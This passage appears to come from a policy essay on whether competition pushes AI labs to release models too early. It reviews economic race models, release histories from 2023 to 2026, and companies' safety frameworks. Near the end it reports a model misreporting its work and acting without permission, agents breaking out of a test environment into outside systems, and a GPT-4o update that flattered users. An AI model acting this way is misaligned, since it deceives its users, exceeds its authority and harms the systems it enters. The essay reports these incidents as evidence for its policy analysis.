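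Even a small advantage for the leader makes the first release much earlier. If the leader's share were 55 percent instead of 70, it would release at 1.05 years, less than half the time a lone firm would take. But this result assumes that the leader keeps its share whatever the follower offers. In Qi's example, a model with a quality of 0.32 keeps 70 percent of the market after a rival releases one with a quality of 0.91. Developers and businesses have switched to better AI models much faster than that. Qi's example also assumes that the leader can't improve its model after releasing it, though real companies do this all the time. Both assumptions exaggerate the damage from an early release.

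### Standards, taxes and waiting periods

Qi uses the same example to rank four policies.

| Policy | Release date in years | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |
| Binding commitments by both firms | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 years | 0.38 | −1.144 |

The last three rows assume that both firms release together, so they make those outcomes look worse than they would be.

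The standard bans any model with a quality below 0.93. At that quality, even a firm without rivals would rather release its model than wait, so both firms release at once. The regulator has to know the right level and be able to measure it. The EU's delay in producing technical standards suggests that this is hard. Qi notes that firms can also release first in countries without such a rule.

As in the earlier example of a project that harms outsiders, the tax delays the first release but does not end the race, because it leaves the reward for leading in place.

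Commitments do almost as well as the standard because the date a lone firm would choose happens to be close to the best date for society. If releases did ten times as much harm, the best date would move to 3.29 years, and an agreement to wait until 2.40 years would allow release about 0.9 years too early. The commitments must also be binding. If firms can break their promises without penalty, Qi expects them to release as early as they would have with no commitments.

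Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period would lower the quality of released models. Suppose a regulator reviews every finished model for 0.19 years, and the firm can't change the model during the review. Qi argues that firms would submit their models 0.19 years sooner to keep the same release date. Quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

In Qi's economic model, a waiting period would not make the leader submit its AI model earlier, even if the AI model's quality cannot improve during review. The wait delays both the leader's and the follower's income by 0.19 years, which reduces each by about 2 percent, so leading becomes worthwhile at the same point in the AI model's development as before. The leader would submit at 0.38 years and release at 0.57, with quality unchanged. Qi's appendix shows that the point at which leading becomes worthwhile does not change, but still gives an earlier submission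 date.

Qi expects a waiting period to help if firms can keep improving their models during it. But a firm could then announce its model 0.19 years early, keep working on it, and release it at 0.38 years as before. A short waiting period would therefore have no effect unless the regulator rejected unfinished models, which would require a quality standard.

### Letting the rival go first

A firm may also want its rival to release first so that it can learn from the rival's launch whether the technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or spend a period testing it. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe system. Because AI companies use similar methods, each firm also learns something about its own system from the other's launch.

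If a system is fairly unlikely to be dangerous, a first-mover advantage can lead both firms to deploy immediately, even though they would earn more in total by testing first. At a higher level of risk, each firm hopes the other will try the technology, and they deploy fewer systems than would be best for them together. At a still higher level, neither firm deploys before testing, whether or not they compete.

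When rival firms use similar technology, each can learn more about the safety of its own system from the other's launch, which is a reason to wait. But if one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to find that it gave up customers for nothing. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, greater similarity makes premature release more likely.

In some cases, each firm will test if it expects the other to test but deploy if it expects the other to deploy. Two outcomes are then possible, and a race can start just because both firms expect a race.

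Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a firm should pay for. Suppose a safe system earns its developer 100 and gives consumers another 200. The developer keeps a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm if the system turns out to be dangerous. If it paid for all the harm, it would wait too long to deploy. This rule gives a monopolist the right incentives, but two competing firms could still rush unless a government also reduced the advantage of going first or regulated deployment directly.

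The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm. Learning from a launch is much less attractive if people can download the system and keep it.

### How much does the prize speed up research?

In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, not when to release it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Slower capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, so in the main example each month of delay reduces the total risk.

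Suppose three labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning a commercial prize worth 3. Each lab also has a business worth 1 whether or not it wins. If there is no catastrophe, each lab can therefore expect a total of 2.

If one lab finishes a month sooner, its expected payoff rises by 2.75 percent. Being paid earlier accounts for 0.25 percent. The other 2.5 percent comes from a 1.67 percentage point increase in its chance of winning, which adds 0.05 to an expected payoff of 2.

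The lab compares this gain with the extra risk to itself. Because it does only a third of the industry's research, speeding up alone adds a third as much risk as if all three labs sped up. It will therefore keep speeding up until a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce risk by three times 2.75 percentage points, or about 8.3 points. Risk here means cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a cumulative hazard of 8.3 percent is a probability of about 8 percent.

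In general, labs race until the risk saved by another month of delay equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The last term, π, is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is half in this example. The 8.3 percent has three parts:

| Reason for accepting the risk | Percent a month |
|---|---|
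| Discounting (r) | 0.25 |
| Harm that falls on rival labs ((N − 1)r) | 0.5 |
| The contest for the prize (κ(N − 1)π) | 7.5 |

If the labs agreed on a common pace, only the 0.25 percent would remain. The labs would take into account the risk to all of them, and one would win the prize however slowly they all went. Gan calculates the outcomes of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
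|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All labs follow the best common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the model, labs that spend almost nothing on research still reach the end of the takeoff period because their computing power is assumed to double every six months.

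### An illustration, not an estimate

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. Discounting and harm to rivals could explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, so he attributed the other 7.5 to the contest. If labs hurry for another reason, such as doubting that AI is dangerous, he has wrongly attributed their hurry to the contest.

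The fitted value implies that a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning. Measuring this ratio would show how much being first is worth, but nobody has done so.

The results also vary considerably with the assumed probability of catastrophe. At a probability of 75 percent, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the best common pace, but only 39 percent if the labs already count the harm to their rivals. At a probability of 25 percent, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

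If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and harm to rivals are enough to make labs use at least half their computing power for research. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the probability at 5 to 10 percent. If lab leaders agree, the model can explain a fast race without a reward for being first. Gan replies that the surveys ask about AI in general, and that the danger of a takeoff at full speed should be higher.

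Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so labs still have reason to hurry. The audits might still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Labs respond to the lower risk by speeding up, which removes some of the benefit.

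### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace at the start and keeps to it. If labs can instead watch each other and respond, they may be able to slow down without an agreement.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop, which they can do only once. A firm that stops ends the danger from its own research and keeps earning money from what it has already built. Continuing increases a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end them. A firm with no active rival therefore stops when the risk of disaster exceeds the rate at which further progress raises its profits.

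In one example, the risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. A firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits by 80 percent a year by moving ahead. The risk reaches 80 percent a year after 3.5 years, and neither firm continues past that point. If one firm stops then, the other sees this and has no reason to go on alone, so either can safely stop. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after 1.9 years. Competition can therefore lead firms to develop the technology further, but they still stop eventually.

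In this model, both firms stop racing in finite time if each learns fairly quickly that the other has stopped, though each would like the other to stop first. If the news takes too long, a firm that stops loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes.

Each firm must also believe that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case where a firm may face a rival that will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race forever. Quicker news does not always help here, because it can lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

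*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's technology. Each unit of a firm's own technology raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race, each gains half a unit more technology a year than if both pace, so its profits grow by an extra 0.5 a year. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 a year, both firms are better off racing and neither will pace.

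But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing would give up profit growth of 1 a year. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, yet each will race if it expects the other to race. If the risk is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

When the risk is in the middle range, the threat of a race can hold both firms to the slower pace, because if one speeds up, the other will too, and both will lose. Secrecy weakens this threat. If firms can see only the models their rivals have released, a cheating firm can race in private for as long as it takes to deploy a model. With a year's delay between development and deployment, it could build a lead worth six months of racing before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can fail in this range if the delay is too long.

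A rule that only made firms hold finished models back for longer could therefore make it harder for them to slow development. Combining such a rule with outside access to unreleased models would be safer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, could tell rivals what a company has developed but not yet released.

*Racing to the precipice* finds the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Its teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use what they learn to reward restraint and respond to cheating. More openness is therefore likely to help only if companies can still change their plans after seeing what their rivals are doing.

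### Fewer firms, or a careful one

Most of these models predict that more firms make the race faster. If a third firm joined Qi's example and the followers split 30 percent of the market, the first release would come at 0.17 years instead of 0.38. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Each added lab is another rival to take the prize from, and it also means that each lab counts a smaller share of the danger as its own.

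In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed amount of resources among the firms, so a new firm does not increase the total. They still find that more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed.

In their model, whether restricting resources such as computing power makes AI safer depends on the number of competitors. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that when there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer because the firm can then pursue both speed and safety. With many competitors, extra resources increase the danger. The economists therefore suggest either limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain, or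 creating a cautious public project.

Such limits could also reduce the benefits of competition. In Gan's model, labs care only about their own future value, so the benefit of lower prices to customers is left out. Qi's model includes the value of AI to users but fixes each firm's market share and leaves out prices. Neither model can therefore show that a merger would make society better off.

The models differ more on whether one careful firm would slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if a firm credibly promises caution. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other business, and speed up when it is worth less. In his main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown has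 almost no effect on rivals.

A large slowdown by one lab has more effect. If one of Gan's labs cut the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement from having all three labs slow down.

Sharing research could remove the reason to race. If the labs in Gan's model immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead and win the prize by working faster. Each lab would also take account of all the danger its research caused, because that research would move the whole industry forward. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

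Real companies could keep some research private or publish it late, and foreign rivals could use what they publish. Qi also argues that a leading firm may release its model sooner if it expects a slower rival to give one away. Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything at once. In Qi's case, only the slower firm opens its model, and the leader has profits to protect until then. A single company's decision to release its model's weights is much closer to Qi's case.

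### Does greater danger slow the race?

Firms may keep racing as AI becomes more dangerous because each expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Suppose a powerful AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and a 40 percent chance of earning its developer 100. Building it is worth −20 to the developer on average, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it gets −60 on average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race under these conditions once there are enough competitors.

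*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also models a race in which a shared catastrophe gives firms no reason to wait. If the danger is the same whoever wins, it lowers the value of racing and of holding back equally, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change which one firms choose. Tan argues that the race will stop only if firms bear enough of the cost of a catastrophe themselves, and calculates how much liability that would take.

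Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger does give firms more reason to slow down, because in their models a firm's choice affects whether the disaster happens. Its rival may slow down in response, or the firm may itself be the leader whose progress creates the danger. Warnings about the technology therefore give a company a reason to slow down if it believes its rivals will respond, but not if it believes they will build the same thing at the same time whatever it does.

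The models also differ on what the extra time does. In Qi's model, a better AI system is always safer, so a firm that works on it for longer reduces the harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that spent the extra time making its system more capable would increase the risk. Labs in Gan's model work on both safety and capability, and delay helps them only if safety research advances fast enough to outweigh the extra months of exposure to dangerous systems. When Gan assumes that safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule have any reason to slow down.

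## Have AI companies released models too early because of rivals?

Economic models can explain why a company might hurry, but we need the history of particular releases to know whether one did. Much of that history comes from companies' own statements, unnamed employees and lawsuits, so it helps to ask four questions about each release. Did a rival's launch, or the prospect of one, change the date? Did the company shorten testing or drop a safeguard? Did harm follow, or did the company withdraw the model? Would the model have come out at about the same time anyway?

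A changed release date is evidence that a company was under pressure from rivals, and shorter testing or a dropped safeguard is evidence that it took less care. Neither proves that it released the model too early, because even a flawed model can be worth having sooner.

| Release | Did a rival affect the date? | Less testing or a dropped safeguard? | Harm or withdrawal? | Would it have come then anyway? |
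|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Probably | Unclear | Hostile replies, then limits on use | Unclear |
| Google's Bard, February to March 2023 | Yes | Reportedly | False answers, no withdrawal | Probably not |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Allegedly | Yes, according to employees | Alleged in lawsuits | Unclear |
| Four companies' models, November 2025 | Unproven | No evidence | No evidence | Probably |
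| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Reportedly, but OpenAI denies it | No clear evidence | No evidence | Within about three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unproven | No, OpenAI added tests | No evidence | It would have come sooner |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Not enough to save the launch | No | Cancelled before release | Never released |

### The chatbots of 2023

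Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search (Goldman, 2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day.

An advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Google called Bard an experiment and at first limited who could use it.

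Google's release of Bard is the clearest case of a rival changing a company's plans, because Google already had the technology and had chosen to wait. But waiting may have protected Google's search business as well as the public, and Bard's early mistakes seem to have embarrassed Google more than they hurt anyone, so it is hard to say that society would have been better off if Google had waited longer.

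Microsoft had little search market share to lose and hoped to take some from Google. Bing's chatbot soon threatened some users and told one that it loved him. Ten days after launching the chatbot, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because the strangest replies came in long conversations. Longer testing could have revealed this problem. *The New York Times* reported that a Microsoft executive had told staff it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later". Microsoft did fix much of the problem quickly.

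### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but said it had not cut corners.

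OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) mentions several other lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, and one about a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

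The employees' accounts are good evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests, but it is uncertain whether this contributed to the deaths, even if everything in the lawsuits is true. The hurried tests covered dangers such as help with making weapons, while the lawsuits concern long, emotional conversations. The boy also began using ChatGPT months after the launch, when OpenAI had had time to make changes. More weeks of the same tests in May 2024 might not have helped him, though tests of how the model treated vulnerable people might have.

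OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later admitted that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other results looked good. There is no evidence that a rival's launch affected this decision, which suggests that a company can ignore a warning even without competitive pressure.

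### Four launches in thirteen days

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025. xAI followed with Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Qi expects competition to produce such clusters of releases, but they can also have several other causes.

AI companies depend on a few chip suppliers, so a new generation of chips can reach several of them at about the same time. They also hire each other's researchers and learn from the same published work. According to Kahn, Google and OpenAI both partly credited better pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for their late 2025 models. If both companies found similar improvements, their models could have been ready together without either one hurrying.

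Chance could also explain some clusters of releases. Suppose four companies each release a major model every 90 days, independently of one another. The chance that all four release dates fall within 12 days of each other is 4 × (12/90)³, or about 1 percent in each 90-day cycle. If they release a model every 45 days, the chance rises to about 8 percent per cycle. A search through several years of releases is therefore likely to find some clusters.

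Rivalry can even cause model releases to cluster by delaying some of them. A company might hold a finished model until a rival launches, so that it can win back press attention. To tell whether rivalry sped up a release, delayed it or had no effect, researchers would need to know when the company had originally planned to release the model.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI on December 1, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. He moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and postponed other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

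A few days before GPT-5.2 launched, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but had brought the date forward because of pressure from competitors. If so, the release came at most 20 days early. The article also noted that OpenAI's release dates often shift because of development problems, limited server capacity or rivals' announcements.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and customers such as Notion and Box had tried it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before the memo.

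That makes it unlikely that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to the memo, but it doesn't explain the release date. A company can finish a model and then time its launch in response to rivals. The pressure also began with the release of Gemini 3, 23 days before GPT-5.2 came out, rather than with the memo.

There is little evidence that OpenAI took less care over GPT-5.2. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release to improve the model, but they may have wanted better performance rather than more safety testing. Simo said GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on almost every measure of safety, including how it responded to users at risk of self-harm. But those were OpenAI's own measures, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still need more work.

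The episode was also less unusual than the phrase "code red" suggests. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several before to focus staff on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). This one delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, so competition held back some products even if it hurried the release of GPT-5.2.

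Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. He may have hurried to avoid a loss that was smaller than he expected, like the structural biologists who overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them.

### A delay and a cancellation

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development for that reason.

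On September 1, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of that announcement, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The companies may have been competing for attention that week, but OpenAI had already delayed the model to add safety tests. OpenAI also limited the release. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).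 OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The early access gave businesses a chance to fix weaknesses in their systems before others could use the model (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). But a few days is little time to repair software, so the lasting limits on the model's cyber abilities probably protected people more than the staggered launch did.

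OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and on September 28 cancelled the release it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks alone. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

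OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model the day before its annual developer conference, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation. If OpenAI had cared only about keeping up with rivals, it would probably have launched the model.

Still, cancelling GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-6 would have. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and two cheaper GPT-6 models had come out the week before (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because business customers would have disliked a model that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions.

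OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, and might have been less strict otherwise. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists recent incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and entered Australian government systems without authorisation.

### Stronger models for a few customers

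When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it offered another model, Mythos 5.1, only to organisations it had chosen. The company gave up sales by doing this, which is evidence that competition does not force developers to release everything they build.

A limited release can also serve a company's own interests. It saves computing power and makes it harder for rivals to train their models on its model's answers. The company can still use the model to speed up its own research, so it may be racing as hard as ever to build the next one.

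Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that month. A company can want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone, so the releases don't necessarily show hypocrisy.

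### Promises that depend on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as another developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

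In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also had reasons that did not depend on a race. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It added that it might need some security that no company could achieve alone, citing research by the think tank RAND. That research found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

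Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
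| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless | No firm promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic is therefore free to go ahead when a race is most likely, which is when a close rival won't wait. Its firmest promises apply when it would lose little by waiting. These promises could still help, because a rival that adopts strong safeguards has some assurance that Anthropic won't undercut it with weaker ones.

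Anthropic has so far weakened its promises about the future but kept all its existing safeguards, Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy started from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from looser requirements that it tightens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they doubt that it would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also welcomed the honesty but complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

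*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to rivals' models when judging the risk of their own. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though some of their clauses on this were vague.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rival developers to its Preparedness Framework. It "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed and check that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's reason is that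 one company can reduce the total risk only so far when a similar model without such safeguards is already available.

Google may take rivals' models into account when it decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) states that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It adds that some protections benefit society much less if only one company adopts them.

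That reasoning makes most sense for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and causes one serious accident a year per million users, while a more careful company has 100 million users and causes 0.2 per million. Together they cause 30 accidents a year. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards and its rate rises to 0.8 per million, it is still safer per user than its rival, but the total rises to 90.

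Williams and colleagues add that companies can't easily see what protections their rivals use, so they may wrongly conclude that a rival is careless. Several companies could also weaken their safeguards at once after one rival does, or each could weaken them in small steps that nobody notices until they add up. There is no well-documented case of a company using one of these clauses to release a model with weaker safeguards, so the clauses are evidence only of how companies might respond to pressure.

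### How long do companies test their models?

There appears to be no public dataset on how long companies test each model before release. The best comparison comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days, while GPT-4's testers had months. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster.

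Automation could explain part of the change. That same month, OpenAI had described a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases, and said experts would still do deeper checks. As with protein structures, less time doesn't prove worse work. But a fast schedule can make testing less thorough. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between required full assessments of its models from three months to six because teams had been putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

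To study AI releases the way economists studied fishing trips, researchers would need to know when each company finished a model, when testers got access, what the testers found and when the company had planned to release it. They could then check whether testing was shorter when a rival was about to launch. They would also have to allow for differences between models, since a small update needs less testing than a model with new and dangerous abilities.

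### Did any legal rule reward the hurry?

None of these cases connects an early release to a patent, a regulatory deadline or any other legal rule. The evidence about motives, where it exists, concerns customers, publicity and rivals' launches.

GPT-5.2 came out three weeks before California began to require transparency reports for new frontier models. But OpenAI had reportedly planned to release it later in December, so the company would have avoided the requirement without hurrying.

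OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019 are a counterexample. In July 2025, Altman postponed their release for more safety tests because releasing them would be irreversible. The models then narrowly missed the EU's cut-off.

The lack of regulation had more to do with Anthropic's revision than any law that rewarded speed. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its policy, it now recommends that outside bodies decide whether each developer has made a good enough case for safety. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for such rules if it believes its own argument.

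## Could the rules that slowed earlier races work for frontier AI?

When a law causes a race, lawmakers can rewrite it, as Congress did after drug companies camped outside the FDA. But the known pressure on AI release dates came from rivals and customers, so a remedy would have to change what a company gains by beating its rivals. Some of the rules for oil and fishing did this, and how well they worked seems to have depended on four conditions.

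| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Something inspectors can measure | Clam quotas, with a tag for every cage | Oil leases, whose owners could not agree how much oil they held |
| A closed group of claimants | The Yates oil field, with the equivalent of two equal firms | East Texas, with more than 1,000 firms |
| Enforcement | Fishing quotas, with landing records and some observers on boats | East Texas, where small producers ignored the limits |
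| Shares that nobody can race for | Federal oil land, where companies formed units before drilling | Scallop quotas based on past catch, which attracted hundreds of extra boats |

### Does frontier AI meet the four conditions?

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to measure because it comes from physical chips, which a few companies supply and which fill large buildings. California's SB 53 already defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

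But regulators would be measuring computing power rather than what the model can do, which is the source of the danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a cap that stays fixed for three years will end up allowing the equivalent of eight times as much computing power as it did at the start. Gan also notes that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its models and study safety, so regulators can't tell how fast it is developing AI by counting them.

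Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts only about five frontier labs. If they were equal in size, the industry would be as concentrated as the Oklahoma City oil field, where a private agreement held until small companies arrived and broke it. An American agreement would not bind AI newcomers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both came within months of the frontier.

Enforcement is weak so far. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, but none limits how fast a company works.

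Dividing up quotas would also be difficult. If companies expected quotas to be based on the chips they owned, they would buy more chips before the quotas began. A government could avoid this by using a past cutoff date, as some fisheries did, but that would favour whoever had already bought the most chips.

### Auctions and lotteries

A government could auction the right to develop frontier AI, as Barzel suggested for new technologies in general. It might sell three licences a year to train models above a certain size. Companies would then compete on how much they bid instead of how fast they move, and the public would receive the money.

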